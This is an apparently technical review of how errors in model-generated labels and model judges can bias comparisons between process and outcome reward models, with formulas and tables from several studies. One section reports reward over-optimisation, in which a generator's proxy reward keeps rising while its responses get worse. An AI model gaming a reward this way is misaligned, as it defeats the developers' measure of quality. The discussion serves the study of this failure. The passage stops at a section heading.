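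Synthetic supervision itself has worked elsewhere. Scale AI's *ToolComp* applied it to questions that take several tool calls to answer. GPT-4o labelled the steps, and the reward models were versions of Llama 3.1 8B. When they ranked several attempts at each question, the PRM's top choice was right more often than the ORM's, by 19% for attempts from a base model and 11% for attempts from a fine-tuned one. The size of the PRM's advantage again depended on the generator.

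The labelling procedure in *ToolComp* gave step labels more of an advantage than OpenAI's, which stopped at the first wrong step. In *ToolComp*, the labelling model rewrites a wrong step and the generator continues from the corrected version, so one attempt can provide labels and corrections for several mistakes. The researchers also had to decide what counted as a step. Each turn has a thought, a choice of tool and an input for that tool, and a labeller can judge the whole turn or each part separately. In OpenAI's work on mathematics, the steps were already defined before labelling began, because OpenAI had trained its generator to put each one on a new line.

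## How the labelling model's errors can favour one method

In the small-scale experiment, the large PRM labelled the same solutions for the small PRM and one of the ORMs, so both learned from its mistakes. Those mistakes cancel out in the comparison only if they change both methods' scores by the same amount.

Let S_A and S_B be the scores that methods A and B would reach with perfect labels, and let b_A and b_B be the amounts by which labelling errors raise or lower those scores. The experiment measures

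(S_A + b_A) − (S_B + b_B) = (S_A − S_B) + (b_A − b_B),

which is the true gap plus the difference between the two biases. Suppose a PRM would score 50% with perfect labels and an ORM 46%. If labelling errors cost the PRM 2 points and the ORM 5, the measured gap is 7 points instead of 4. If the costs are the other way round, it is 1 point.

Lightman and colleagues conclude that a large reward model can reliably stand in for human supervision of smaller ones, but they didn't measure either bias. That would have required human labels on the small generator's solutions. We can still infer the likely direction of each bias from the rules that produced the labels and from error rates measured on other models.

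### False alarms add up in outcome labels

The large PRM's outcome label is "correct" only if every step passes, so a single false alarm makes the label wrong for a correct solution. Suppose the labelling model flags a sound step with probability f, independently at each step. A correct solution with T steps passes with probability (1 − f)^T, so its outcome label is wrong with probability

1 − (1 − f)^T.

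The step labels before the false alarm are still right. The flagged step gets a wrong label and the later steps get none. Each step label that the PRM receives on a correct solution therefore has probability f of being wrong, however long the solution is. With f at 2%, the formula gives these results:

| Steps in a correct solution | Outcome labels that are wrong | Step labels that are wrong | Average number of step labels kept |
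|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 2% | 4.8 |
| 10 | 18% | 2% | 9.1 |
| 30 | 45% | 2% | 22.7 |

False alarms on correct solutions therefore probably exaggerate the PRM's lead over the ORM trained on the large PRM's labels. The effect would be smaller if false alarms clustered in a few unusual solutions, because fewer outcome labels would be wrong.

A false-alarm rate of 2% is realistic for at least one PRM. Zheng and colleagues used their ProcessBench benchmark to test a 7-billion-parameter PRM they had trained on PRM800K. The false-alarm rates below are estimates calculated from the measured pass rates, assuming that false alarms are independent and that every solution has the average length.

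| Problems | Average steps in correct solutions | Correct solutions passed | Implied false alarms per step | First mistake located in flawed solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.1 | 95.3% | 0.9% | 53.1% |
| MATH | 6.0 | 90.1% | 1.7% | 48.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 8.7 | 87.3% | 1.5% | 35.7% |
| Omni-MATH | 7.4 | 86.3% | 2.0% | 29.8% |

OpenAI's large PRM was probably more accurate than this one, but its 20% threshold made false alarms more likely. OpenAI's solutions also had more steps, because each line counted as a step.

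Errors can also add up in the PRM itself, when it combines its step scores into a score for the solution. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, the expected squared error in the logarithm of a PRM's score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an ORM's stays below a fixed limit. In their tests across 14 subjects, PRMs fell further behind ORMs at telling right solutions from wrong ones as the solutions got longer.

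Some of this would happen even with perfect labels, since no PRM learns them perfectly, and that part is included in the true gap. But noisy labels make each step score less accurate, and combining the scores compounds the errors. In that study, a language model labelled the steps and an answer key provided the outcome labels, so labelling errors affected only the PRMs.

### Missed mistakes can do more harm to step labels

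If a solution has one mistake and the labelling model misses it, the outcome label and the step labels are both wrong. If it has several, the outcome label is right as long as the model catches at least one. Suppose the model misses each mistake independently with probability m. The chance that it wrongly approves a solution with k mistakes is then m^k. With m at 40%, that is 40% for one mistake, 16% for two and about 6% for three. But the model still misses the first mistake 40% of the time, however many follow, and the step labels are wrong whenever it does.

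| What the labelling model does | Outcome label | Step labels |
|---|---|---|
| Flags a sound step in a correct solution | wrong | right until the false alarm |
| Flags a sound step before the real mistake | right | wrong location, and the real mistake gets no label |
| Misses the first mistake but flags a later step | right | the first mistake is labelled correct |
| Misses every mistake | wrong | every mistake is labelled correct |

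In the second and third cases, the ORM gets the right label for the wrong reason, while the PRM learns something false. Both cases involve flawed solutions, and most solutions to hard problems are flawed. Labelling errors can therefore favour either method, depending on how many solutions are correct and which errors are common. The PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained failed to locate the first mistake much more often than it rejected a correct solution.

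Two experiments have measured how much wrong labels hurt, each with a different kind of error. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* trained a reward model on outcome labels in a way that also produces a score for each step. Replacing 5% of the correct training solutions with flawed ones, still labelled correct, lowered the average ProcessBench score from 64.31 to 62.43. Replacing 20% lowered it only to 61.95, so the drop wasn't proportional to the number of errors.

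Lee and colleagues instead flipped PRM800K's step labels at random, varying the share of solutions affected and the chance of flipping each step. The standard PRM, which outputs a score directly, was highly sensitive to these errors, while a PRM that writes out its checking before giving a verdict was more robust.

We can't compare the sizes of the two effects because the experiments used different models, tests and amounts of noise. Neither experiment reproduces the errors of a labelling model, which are more systematic than random flips and tend to involve plausible mistakes. But the second result is a reason not to assume that step labels are always more robust to labelling errors.

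### How the threshold affects each kind of label

Lowering the threshold for calling a step wrong catches more mistakes but also causes more false alarms. This trade-off can affect the two kinds of label differently. The first two rows of the example below are invented error rates, and the other rows are calculated from them. Each solution has ten steps, and each flawed solution has a single mistake, at step 6.

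| | Threshold of 50% | Threshold of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per sound step | 0.5% | 2% |
| Mistakes missed | 50% | 30% |
| Wrong outcome labels when 10% of solutions are correct | 44% | 24% |
| Wrong outcome labels when 80% of solutions are correct | 13% | 20% |
| Mistakes located correctly by the step labels | 49% | 63% |

The lower threshold gives the ORM much better labels on hard problems and worse ones on easy problems. The PRM's labels locate more mistakes correctly in both cases, but they also wrongly flag one sound step in 50 instead of one in 200. An experimenter who chose the threshold based on the quality of the step labels could therefore unintentionally put the ORM at a disadvantage.

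The rule also ignores some of the information in the large PRM's probabilities. Suppose each step of a ten-step solution has a 15% chance of being wrong. Every step is below the 20% threshold, so the outcome label is "correct". But the large PRM ranks solutions by multiplying the probabilities that each step is right, which gives this solution a 20% chance (0.85¹⁰) of having no wrong steps. If instead one step has a 25% chance of being wrong and the other nine have 1% each, the product is 69%, yet the outcome label is "incorrect". Basing the outcome label on the product might have given the ORM better training data.

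Lightman and colleagues report results for only one threshold. They could have tried others without any new labelling, because the large PRM had already given every step a probability, but they would have had to retrain the small reward models.

No single threshold is likely to suit problems of every difficulty. Zheng and colleagues chose thresholds for two public PRMs on grade-school problems and applied them to harder ones. On OlympiadBench, the larger PRM passed 31.9% of correct solutions. With a threshold chosen for that benchmark, it passed 48.1% and located 18.9% of mistakes, up from 17.9%.

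A model's probabilities can be accurate on some problems and too high on others. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that leading PRMs often overestimate the chance that a partial solution will end correctly. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) adjusted a model judge's probabilities using about 1,000 labelled answers. Even after this adjustment, on problems that the model being trained mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were correct. Lightman and colleagues don't say whether the large PRM's slight bias towards labelling steps as correct was stronger on hard problems.

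### Whether a larger labelling model is a better one

Larger models usually make fewer labelling errors in mathematics, but they don't necessarily make fewer of every kind. Zheng and colleagues prompted general language models to find the first mistake in each solution. These are the results for four sizes of Qwen2.5, a model family from 2024:

| Parameters | Average ProcessBench score | Correct solutions passed (OlympiadBench) | First mistakes located (OlympiadBench) |
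|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 32.6 | 33.9% | 26.5% |
| 14 billion | 52.2 | 78.8% | 31.5% |
| 32 billion | 49.3 | 95.9% | 25.3% |
| 72 billion | 61.2 | 92.6% | 38.7% |

The 32-billion-parameter model scored lower on average than the 14-billion one because it was more lenient. If an experimenter labelled the data with the larger model instead of the smaller one, far fewer correct OlympiadBench solutions would get a wrong outcome label (4% instead of 21%), but the step labels would locate fewer mistakes. The ORM might then do better relative to the PRM, even though neither training method had changed.

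Training for the task can matter more than size. The 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on human step labels averaged 56.5, well above the prompted 32-billion-parameter model.

Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, found something similar for preferences between chatbot responses. They trained three models, with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 8 billion parameters, on human preferences and had them label more pairs of responses. GPT-4 labelled the same pairs from a prompt alone. They then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter chatbot on each set of labels. The chatbots trained on the three models' labels performed nearly the same, and the one trained on the smallest model's labels sometimes beat the one trained on GPT-4's.

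Despite this result, size may still matter for checking mathematics, where mistakes are more objective and Zheng and colleagues found large differences. Tao and Li also scored the chatbots with another reward model, so their test relied on a proxy for human judgement.

### What the large PRM inherits from its own training

In the small-scale comparison, the small models were trained on solutions that had not been selected for convincing wrong answers. The large PRM that labelled those solutions was trained on PRM800K, which had been selected this way, so its labels may be better or worse than if it had learned from random solutions.

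The labelling model also had to judge unfamiliar text. The small generator was much weaker than the one behind PRM800K, so it probably made cruder mistakes, the kind the selection loop had skipped. Crude mistakes may be easy to spot, even for a model that saw few of them in training. But the model could mark clumsy but correct steps as wrong, and those errors would hurt the outcome labels most. If the small generator wrote one step per line, as the PRM800K generator did, its solutions would have looked more familiar.

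*Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) found that ORMs performed worse on solutions from a generator that hadn't written their training data, although a reward model trained on a weaker generator's solutions could still help a stronger generator. OpenAI's labelling model went the other way, since it was trained on a stronger generator's solutions and then used to label a weaker one's. OpenAI's test on recent exams doesn't show whether this change affected the model's accuracy, because it changed the problems but kept the same generator.

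The large PRM had also learned to judge steps rather than whole solutions, and its outcome labels came from applying a rule to its step judgements. A useful check would be to train a second labelling model on human verdicts about whole solutions and use its outcome labels to train the ORM. If the small PRM still outperformed the ORM, the result would be less likely to depend on how OpenAI had trained the labelling model.

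### When the labelling model and the learner are related

The small reward models were similar in design to the large PRM, which could also affect the comparison. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies a related problem, in which a language model judges student models trained on its outputs.

They gave 30,000 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, on each one's responses. The three large models then judged pairs of the resulting students on two sets of open-ended questions.

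For students i and j, trained on the outputs of judges i and j, the leakage score is

½ × [(W_ii − A_i)/A_i + (W_jj − A_j)/A_j],

where W_ii is the win rate that judge i gives its own student and A_i is the average of the win rates that the two judges give that student. Suppose each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other judge gives that student 40%. The average is 50%, so the leakage score is (60 − 50)/50, or 20%. If the judges agree about both students, the score is zero.

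For the Mistral students, the score was 23.6% for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The Qwen scores followed the same pattern, at 27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7%. A score near zero doesn't prove that two judges are unbiased, because the measure can't detect a preference they share. The main experiment had no human verdicts, so it shows that judges lean towards their own students but not which student was better.

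The researchers then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data, using GPT-4o, Gemini and the Mistral students:

| Relation between the data's author and the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Author trained on the judge's outputs, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Author trained on the judge's outputs, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
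| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The bias seems to come partly from style. When another model rewrote the responses to remove stylistic features, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was higher with smaller student models and lowest on mathematical questions.

Lightman and colleagues' small reward models learned from the large PRM's verdicts, not from text it had written. Li, Sun and colleagues tested a closer case, training student models on the judge's preferences between pairs of responses, and found a leakage score of only 5.2%. That result and the low leakage in mathematics suggest that any similar effect in OpenAI's experiment was small. The small PRM and the ORM trained on the large PRM's outcome labels were also equally related to the large PRM, although the small PRM received more of its judgements and so had more to copy.

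### What testing on final answers rules out

OpenAI's experiment avoided the main danger that *Preference Leakage* describes, because the labelling model didn't judge the results. The experimenters graded each reward model's picks by their final answers, so a reward model got no credit just for agreeing with the large PRM.

Lightman and colleagues give an example of a mistake that the large PRM missed. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The solution counts five ways to exchange balls of the same colour, out of 30 possible exchanges, and answers 1/6. But Bob has two balls of the colour that Alice gave him, so there are ten ways and the answer is 1/3. If a small reward model learned to rate this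 reasoning as correct, it would pick the wrong answer, which would lower its score.

Agnihotri and Kapoor used the same safeguard. They trained a small model with rewards from a judge that never saw the reference answers, then tested the model against those answers. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when the rewards came from the answer key. Random rewards raised accuracy by only 0.65 points. An imperfect labeller can therefore produce real improvements that an independent test can confirm.

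However, the two biases can still differ when the methods are tested on final answers. Copying the labelling model's mistakes may lower both methods' scores, but one can fall further than the other. A final-answer test also misses some copied mistakes, because flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer is still marked correct.

The ORM trained on final answers provides a further check, because its labels contain none of the large PRM's errors. The small PRM beat this ORM too, so false alarms in outcome labels can't explain that result, although the large PRM's training on human labels might. The ORM trained on the large PRM's outcome labels also beat the final-answer ORM, so the other advantages of those labels outweighed any harm from the false alarms.

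The size of the small PRM's lead over the ORM trained on the large PRM's labels is less certain, because accumulated false alarms could inflate it. Lightman and colleagues consider this the more relevant comparison.

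## Checking a labelling model against human judgement

The most direct way to check whether a labelling model's errors favour one method is to run the same comparison twice, once with the model's labels and once with human labels. Researchers seldom do this because human labels are expensive. Many instead report how often the model agrees with people, and some avoid the question by treating the model's judgements as the truth.

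### A reward model as the definition of truth

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied over-optimisation, in which a language model's reward keeps rising while its responses get worse. Measuring this with people would have taken an enormous number of judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from an earlier OpenAI project and defined its scores as the true quality of a response. They call this the gold reward model. The experiment had four stages:

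1. A generator wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts.
2. The gold model scored both responses, and the higher-scoring one always counted as preferred.
3. The researchers used 100,000 of these comparisons to train and validate smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimised the generator's responses against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-N, and had the gold model score the results.

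For best-of-N, the gain in gold score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd), where d² = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

Here d measures how far selection moves the responses from the generator's usual output, and α and β depend on the proxy. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at a gain of 1.25 when N is about 1,400. By N = 60,000 the gain falls to 1.16, although the proxy's score is still rising. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000, then confirmed it up to N = 60,000, which they could hardly have done with human judges.

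A fixed artificial judge can therefore show how well a method recovers a judge's preferences from its labels, and how far developers can trust the result. It can't show whether using human judges would have led to the same conclusion. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their experiment is that it leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. They also warn that the results might not transfer because reward models are substantially correlated with one another. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxies, to represent human preferences that are too complex for a reward model to capture fully. But a large model may be hard to imitate for different reasons than people are.

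The design remains popular for comparing training methods. In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared alignment algorithms using a 340-billion-parameter reward model both to label the training data and to score the results. They write that any reasonable reward model would do, since the experiment treats its scores as the truth. The design made small effects easier to see. Training on prompts like those in the test clearly earned higher rewards than training on synthetic prompts, while scores on MT-Bench, a popular chatbot benchmark, were too noisy to show much. But the comparison identifies the algorithm that scores best under this particular reward model.

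Gold models also differ from people because their judgements never contradict each other. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeats the design with a 70-billion-parameter judge and includes runs with noise in the preferences. Its formula for the gains fits well with and without the noise. Adding noise makes the setting more realistic, but random noise may not resemble human inconsistency.

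### Running the contest with people as well

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of training a chatbot on choices between two responses, and ran the comparison separately with human and simulated labels. Crowdworkers chose between responses to 10,000 instructions, at a cost of $3,000, and simulated annotators did the same for the same instructions. The simulator used 13 annotators, made by giving different prompts to GPT-4, ChatGPT and an older OpenAI model, Davinci003. It also flipped a quarter of the training labels at random to imitate people's inconsistency.

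The researchers used each method to train a model on simulated preferences, then had the simulated annotators judge the model without the flips. They then used the more promising methods to train models on human preferences and had people judge those models. A model's score was its win rate against Davinci003 on 805 instructions.

| System | Simulated win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (ready-made) | 79.0% | 69.8% |
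| ChatGPT (ready-made) | 61.4% | 52.9% |
| PPO, a reinforcement learning method | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration (fine-tuning on best-of-N picks) | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME (fine-tuning on preferred responses) | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Davinci001 (ready-made) | 24.4% | 32.5% |
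| LLaMA 7B (ready-made) | 11.3% | 6.5% |

The human and simulated rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. They differ only in the order of two pairs. People ranked PPO above ChatGPT, and the model fine-tuned on 10,000 examples above the one fine-tuned on 52,000, while the simulator did the opposite. Some of the high correlation comes from easy cases, since any sensible judge would put GPT-4 first and LLaMA 7B last. Without the four ready-made models, the correlation is 0.94.

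Two of the remaining six systems learned only from worked examples, so just the other four tested the preference labels as training data. The simulator ranked all four in the same order as people did. A random ordering would match one time in 24, so this is good evidence, though from a small sample.

However, a rank correlation ignores the size of the gaps. ChatGPT's win rate was 14.6 points above PPO's in simulation but 2.2 points below it with human judges. Expert iteration improved on the model it started from by 5.2 points in simulation but only 1.4 with people. Binary FeedME made almost no difference in simulation but lowered the win rate by 6.4 points with people. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so chance could explain part of these discrepancies, including both changes of order. But a developer deciding whether a method is worth its cost needs to know the size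 of the gain, and the simulator predicted that much less reliably than it predicted the order.

### Human-level agreement with the wrong winner

Dubois and colleagues had first tried a much simpler simulator, a single GPT-4 prompt. It agreed with people 65% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other (66%). The pool of 13 annotators, before the label flips, also agreed with people 65% of the time, so judged by agreement alone it was no better than the single prompt.

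The difference appeared when they optimised the chatbots harder. With human preferences, win rates rose and then fell as PPO ran for longer or best-of-N chose from more samples. With GPT-4's preferences, win rates never fell. Although GPT-4's labels had human-level agreement, using them put best-of-1024 far ahead of PPO, which people preferred.

GPT-4 was probably too consistent. The researchers measured how often one judgement differed from the majority of three others from the same source. The rate was 35% for people, 10% for GPT-4, 26% for the pool, and 43% for the pool with label flips. A reward model can copy a consistent judge more accurately, which leaves fewer errors for the chatbot to exploit.

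Adding the label flips to the pool reproduced the rise and fall seen with people. In further tests, the flips caused most of this effect, and the variety of annotators mattered less. Dubois and colleagues chose 25% because it was the lowest flip rate they tested that produced over-optimisation. They therefore adjusted the simulator until it matched this human result, rather than using it to predict the result. The method rankings are more convincing evidence that the simulator can stand in for people.

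Training on the more realistic simulator's labels also produced worse chatbots. When people judged the outputs, a PPO model trained on those labels won 43% of the time, slightly less than the model it started from, which won 44%. A PPO model trained on GPT-4's more consistent labels won 50%, and one trained on human labels won 55%. A labelling model that is good for building a product can therefore be a poor choice for comparing methods.

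OpenAI's large PRM was also a very consistent labeller, since it applied one fixed threshold to one set of probabilities. People label steps less consistently, and *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) notes that high agreement between step annotators is hard to achieve. Two people may agree that a solution is wrong but disagree about where it first goes wrong. Replacing them with a consistent model would then remove more noise from the step labels than from the outcome labels. This would favour the small PRM, but nobody has measured whether it happened.

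### What an agreement rate leaves out

An agreement rate counts a judge's mistakes but doesn't show which method they help. In this invented example, a labelling model judges 100 picks from each of two reward models and agrees with people on 90% of them in both cases:

| | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound picks, according to people | 60 | 55 |
| Sound picks that the labelling model rejects | 10 | 0 |
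| Flawed picks that it accepts | 0 | 10 |
| Sound picks, according to the labelling model | 50 | 65 |

A labelling model can put method B 15 points ahead when method A is actually 5 points better. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that a judge with agreement rate r can misstate a score by up to 1 − r in either direction, unless the true score is extreme. Agreement alone therefore guarantees the right order only when the true gap exceeds 2(1 − r), which is 30 points at 85% agreement. To guarantee the right order for the 5.8-point gap between OpenAI's large reward models, agreement would have to be above 97%. These are worst cases, and a real judge's errors will usually be more evenly spread.

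But in one common situation, when the models being compared are more accurate than the judge, the judge's errors can put them in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and two newer models get all of those right and some of the others. One answers 85 correctly and the other 90. If we mark them against the judge's answers, the first model scores 95 and the second scores 90, because a model loses a point whenever it correctly answers a question the judge got wrong. Dorner and colleagues also had Llama 3 70B, which is right on 79% of the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, mark ten leading models on it. The resulting ranking was badly out of order.

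Researchers still often cite agreement with people to justify using a model judge. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time. That result does not guarantee similar agreement for a different judge on a different task. Even a new agreement figure may rest on few human scores. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of 54 test items, and a model calibrated against them labelled the other 39. As the paper acknowledges, its agreement figures mostly measure agreement with that model.

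Chang, Mao and Qi (2026), in *PADMÉ*, give a more informative check. They produced pairs of AI agent transcripts by instructing the agent to behave better in one than in the other, and used the instructions as labels. They then used two small language models to filter out pairs on which the models disagreed with the label. Panels of three people judged 150 of the original pairs. The labels matched the panel majority on 73.3% of these 150 pairs and on 84.6% of the 104 that survived the filter. These figures imply that the labels matched the majority on only 22 of the 46 discarded pairs, no better than chance, so the filter was removing bad labels.

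The filter also kept only cases on which two particular models agreed, so any later comparison could favour evaluators that resemble them. The human check covered only first attempts, but 230 of the final 1,000 pairs came from retries on cases that had already failed the filter. The 84.6% figure may not apply to those pairs.

### Correcting a model's verdicts with a human sample

If a labelling model judges the results of an experiment, researchers can correct the model's average error with a small sample of human labels. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a general method for this that gives valid confidence intervals whatever model is used.

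Suppose reward models A and B each pick a solution to many problems. We score a problem +1 if only A's pick is sound, −1 if only B's is, and 0 otherwise. Let m be this score according to the labelling model and h the score according to people. The labelling model judges every problem, and people judge a random sample. The estimated gap is

average of m where only the model judged + average of (h − m) where people judged too.

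The first average is the estimate from the model's scores alone, and the second corrects it. If the model's scores put A ahead by 7 points on 100,000 problems, but overstate A's lead by 3 points on 200 problems that people also judge, the corrected lead is 4 points.

The correction is uncertain because it comes from only 200 problems. If the paired differences h − m have a standard deviation of 0.5, the 95% margin of error is

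1.96 × 0.5 / √200 = 0.069,

or about 7 points either way, so B could still be better. Reducing the margin to 2 points takes (1.96 × 0.5 / 0.02)², or about 2,400, human-labelled problems. Having the model judge another million problems would hardly help, because nearly all the uncertainty is in the correction.

A poor labelling model can make the estimate less precise than one based on human labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses a version of the estimate that multiplies the model's scores by a weight λ in both averages. At λ = 1 this is the formula above, and at λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, and with a suitable weight it is at least as precise as with human labels alone.

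The human sample has to be random. PRM800K's labels wouldn't do, for example, because OpenAI didn't choose its solutions at random.

Another approach is to estimate the judge's error rates and work backwards. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds these rates into its estimate, and notes that most evaluations either treat the judge's verdicts as truth or use rough corrections. In the simplest version, a judge that accepts a share t of sound solutions and f of flawed ones will accept a share a overall, and the true share of sound solutions is

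(a − f) / (t − f).

If the judge accepts 90% of method A's sound picks, 20% of its flawed ones and 62% of its picks overall, the true share of sound picks is (0.62 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20), or 60%. To compare methods, we need these rates for each one separately. If the judge also accepts 62% of method B's picks and 90% of its sound ones, but accepts 30% of its flawed ones, B's true share is only 53%. Using A's error rates for both methods would make them look equal.

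Collecting the model's verdicts more efficiently can't replace this kind of correction. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a more efficient way to choose which pairs a judge should compare when looking for the best items. Without a correction for the judge's bias, the method raised the share of the best items found only from 0.50 to 0.51.

Corrections help in practice, but not uniformly. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) tested prediction-powered inference and a related method, design-based supervised learning, on four sets of short texts. On average, both came closer to a reference analysis than a small set of expert labels alone. Design-based supervised learning did better overall but varied more between datasets. The tests assumed that the experts were always right, which is harder to defend for step labels.

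### Why a judge no better than the judged saves at most half

How many human labels a model can save depends on how closely its verdicts follow people's. Dorner and colleagues proved that, even with unlimited model verdicts, the best unbiased method saves at most a share ρ² of the human labels, where ρ is the correlation between the model's verdicts and people's.

A judge's rate of agreement with people is a poor guide to how many human labels it saves. Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are sound. A judge that rejects 20 of the sound ones and all the flawed ones agrees with people 80% of the time. Its ρ² is 0.375, so 625 human labels can replace 1,000. A judge that accepts everything also agrees 80% of the time but saves no labels.

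Their main theorem covers a judge whose agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the true score of the model under test. In that case ρ² can't exceed one half, so using the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half. The theorem assumes that verdicts are either right or wrong, that the human labels are a random sample, and that the method treats the judge as a black box and gives an unbiased estimate.

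The practical savings were usually smaller. On MMLU and MT-Bench, right-or-wrong verdicts saved less than half the labels, except when leading 2024 models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities increased the savings somewhat, and raised them to slightly more than half when Llama 3.1 405B judged Llama 3 70B.

Larger savings are possible when judging is much easier than doing the task, or when developers have plenty of data to train a specialised judge. OpenAI's small-scale experiment may have been such a case, because its large PRM was far more capable than the models whose work it labelled. A laboratory testing its strongest model has no far more capable model to use as a judge.

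The theorem doesn't directly limit head-to-head contests between closely matched methods. Each method wins about half the time, so any judge that does better than chance falls outside the theorem's condition. The correlation still limits the savings, though. If the judge's errors are equally common in both directions, ρ is 2r − 1, which gives these results:

| Agreement with people | Human labels saved, at most |
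|---|---|
| 65% | 9% |
| 80% | 36% |
| 90% | 64% |

A judge with the 65% agreement found in *AlpacaFarm* would save very few human labels in a close contest, partly because people disagree so much about chatbot responses. A single crowdworker, with 66% agreement, would be only slightly more useful as a substitute for the majority view.

### What OpenAI compared with people

Lightman and colleagues have only indirect evidence for their claim that a large reward model "can reliably approximate human supervision", because they report no agreement rate between the large PRM and people. The large PRM was good at picking solutions with correct final answers, but that doesn't show how often its step labels match people's. The researchers give four examples of mistakes it missed, but not how common such mistakes are. They also observed that it leaned slightly towards labelling steps correct, presumably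 by comparing its labels with human ones, but they give no figure. The paper's only agreement threshold applies to the human labellers, who had to match the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions.

OpenAI already had suitable material for a basic check. In each of the ten main rounds of data collection, the researchers set aside 10 to 20 problems for quality control and marked which steps a labeller could reasonably call wrong. They left the labels on these problems out of training, so they could have tested the large PRM on them. With 200 solutions, they could have measured an agreement rate of around 85% to within about 5 points. But those solutions came from the large generator, so the check would have missed any extra errors the PRM made on the small generator's solutions.

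Prediction-powered inference can't correct the small-scale result, because the large PRM labelled the training data, while the tests were graded against an answer key. Human labels on a sample could show how many training labels were wrong, but not how those errors changed what each reward model learned. Measuring that effect requires training on human labels, as Dubois and colleagues did.

The smallest dataset in OpenAI's experiment had one solution per problem. If it covered all 12,000 training problems, people would have had to label 12,000 solutions to replace the large PRM's labels, about a sixth as many as they labelled for PRM800K. OpenAI could have derived outcome labels from the human step labels by the same rule it applied to the large PRM's step labels. It could then have trained a small PRM and a small ORM on the human labels, and compared the gap between them with the gap under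 the large PRM's labels. This would have shown whether the large PRM's labels gave either method an advantage at that dataset size.

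## Later comparisons of the two kinds of label on shared data

Lee and colleagues ran something close to the experiment that OpenAI left out. They trained an ORM and a PRM on the same human-labelled solutions from PRM800K. They derived the ORM's labels from the step labels, counting a solution as correct only if people had approved every step. They then repeated the comparison in 14 subjects, from law to engineering, with step labels from a language model. The PRM did better in mathematics, but the two tied across the 14 subjects.

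They also varied how the reward model produces its score. A scoring model reads the solution and outputs a number. A critiquing model writes a critique of the solution, then outputs "Yes" or "No", and its score is the average probability of "Yes" over 10 or 16 critiques. Either kind can be trained on outcome labels or step labels, which makes four reward models. The critiquing PRM judges each step and stops at the first one it rejects.

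### Mathematics with human labels

In mathematics, the reward models started from language models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. In best-of-16 selection on GSM8K and MATH, the scoring PRM picked correct answers more often than the scoring ORM. The smaller scoring ORM did worse than majority voting.

The solutions came from OpenAI's selection loop, so this is weaker confirmation of the 2023 result than it appears. Only about one in seven solutions reaches the right answer, which leaves an ORM with few correct examples. Lee and colleagues mention balancing right and wrong examples for the critiquing models but not for the scoring models. If they trained the scoring ORM on PRM800K's original proportions of right and wrong solutions, the data favoured the PRM, as in 2023.

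The imbalance matters even more in their other test, in which a reward model had to predict whether the final answer of each ProcessBench solution was right. A score above 0.5 counted as "right", and half of the answers were right. An ORM that had learned PRM800K's proportions would need evidence of about six to one in a solution's favour before its score passed 0.5. Even so, the 7-billion-parameter scoring PRM did slightly worse than the ORM on the two Olympiad benchmarks.

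The critiquing models were trained on balanced sets of similar size, with 34,286 outcome critiques and 35,666 step critiques, and among these models the ORM performed slightly better. We would expect this if imbalance had hurt the scoring ORM's performance. But writing a critique may also help an ORM find mistakes that its labels don't locate. Training a scoring ORM on balanced data would help separate these explanations.

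### A tie across 14 subjects

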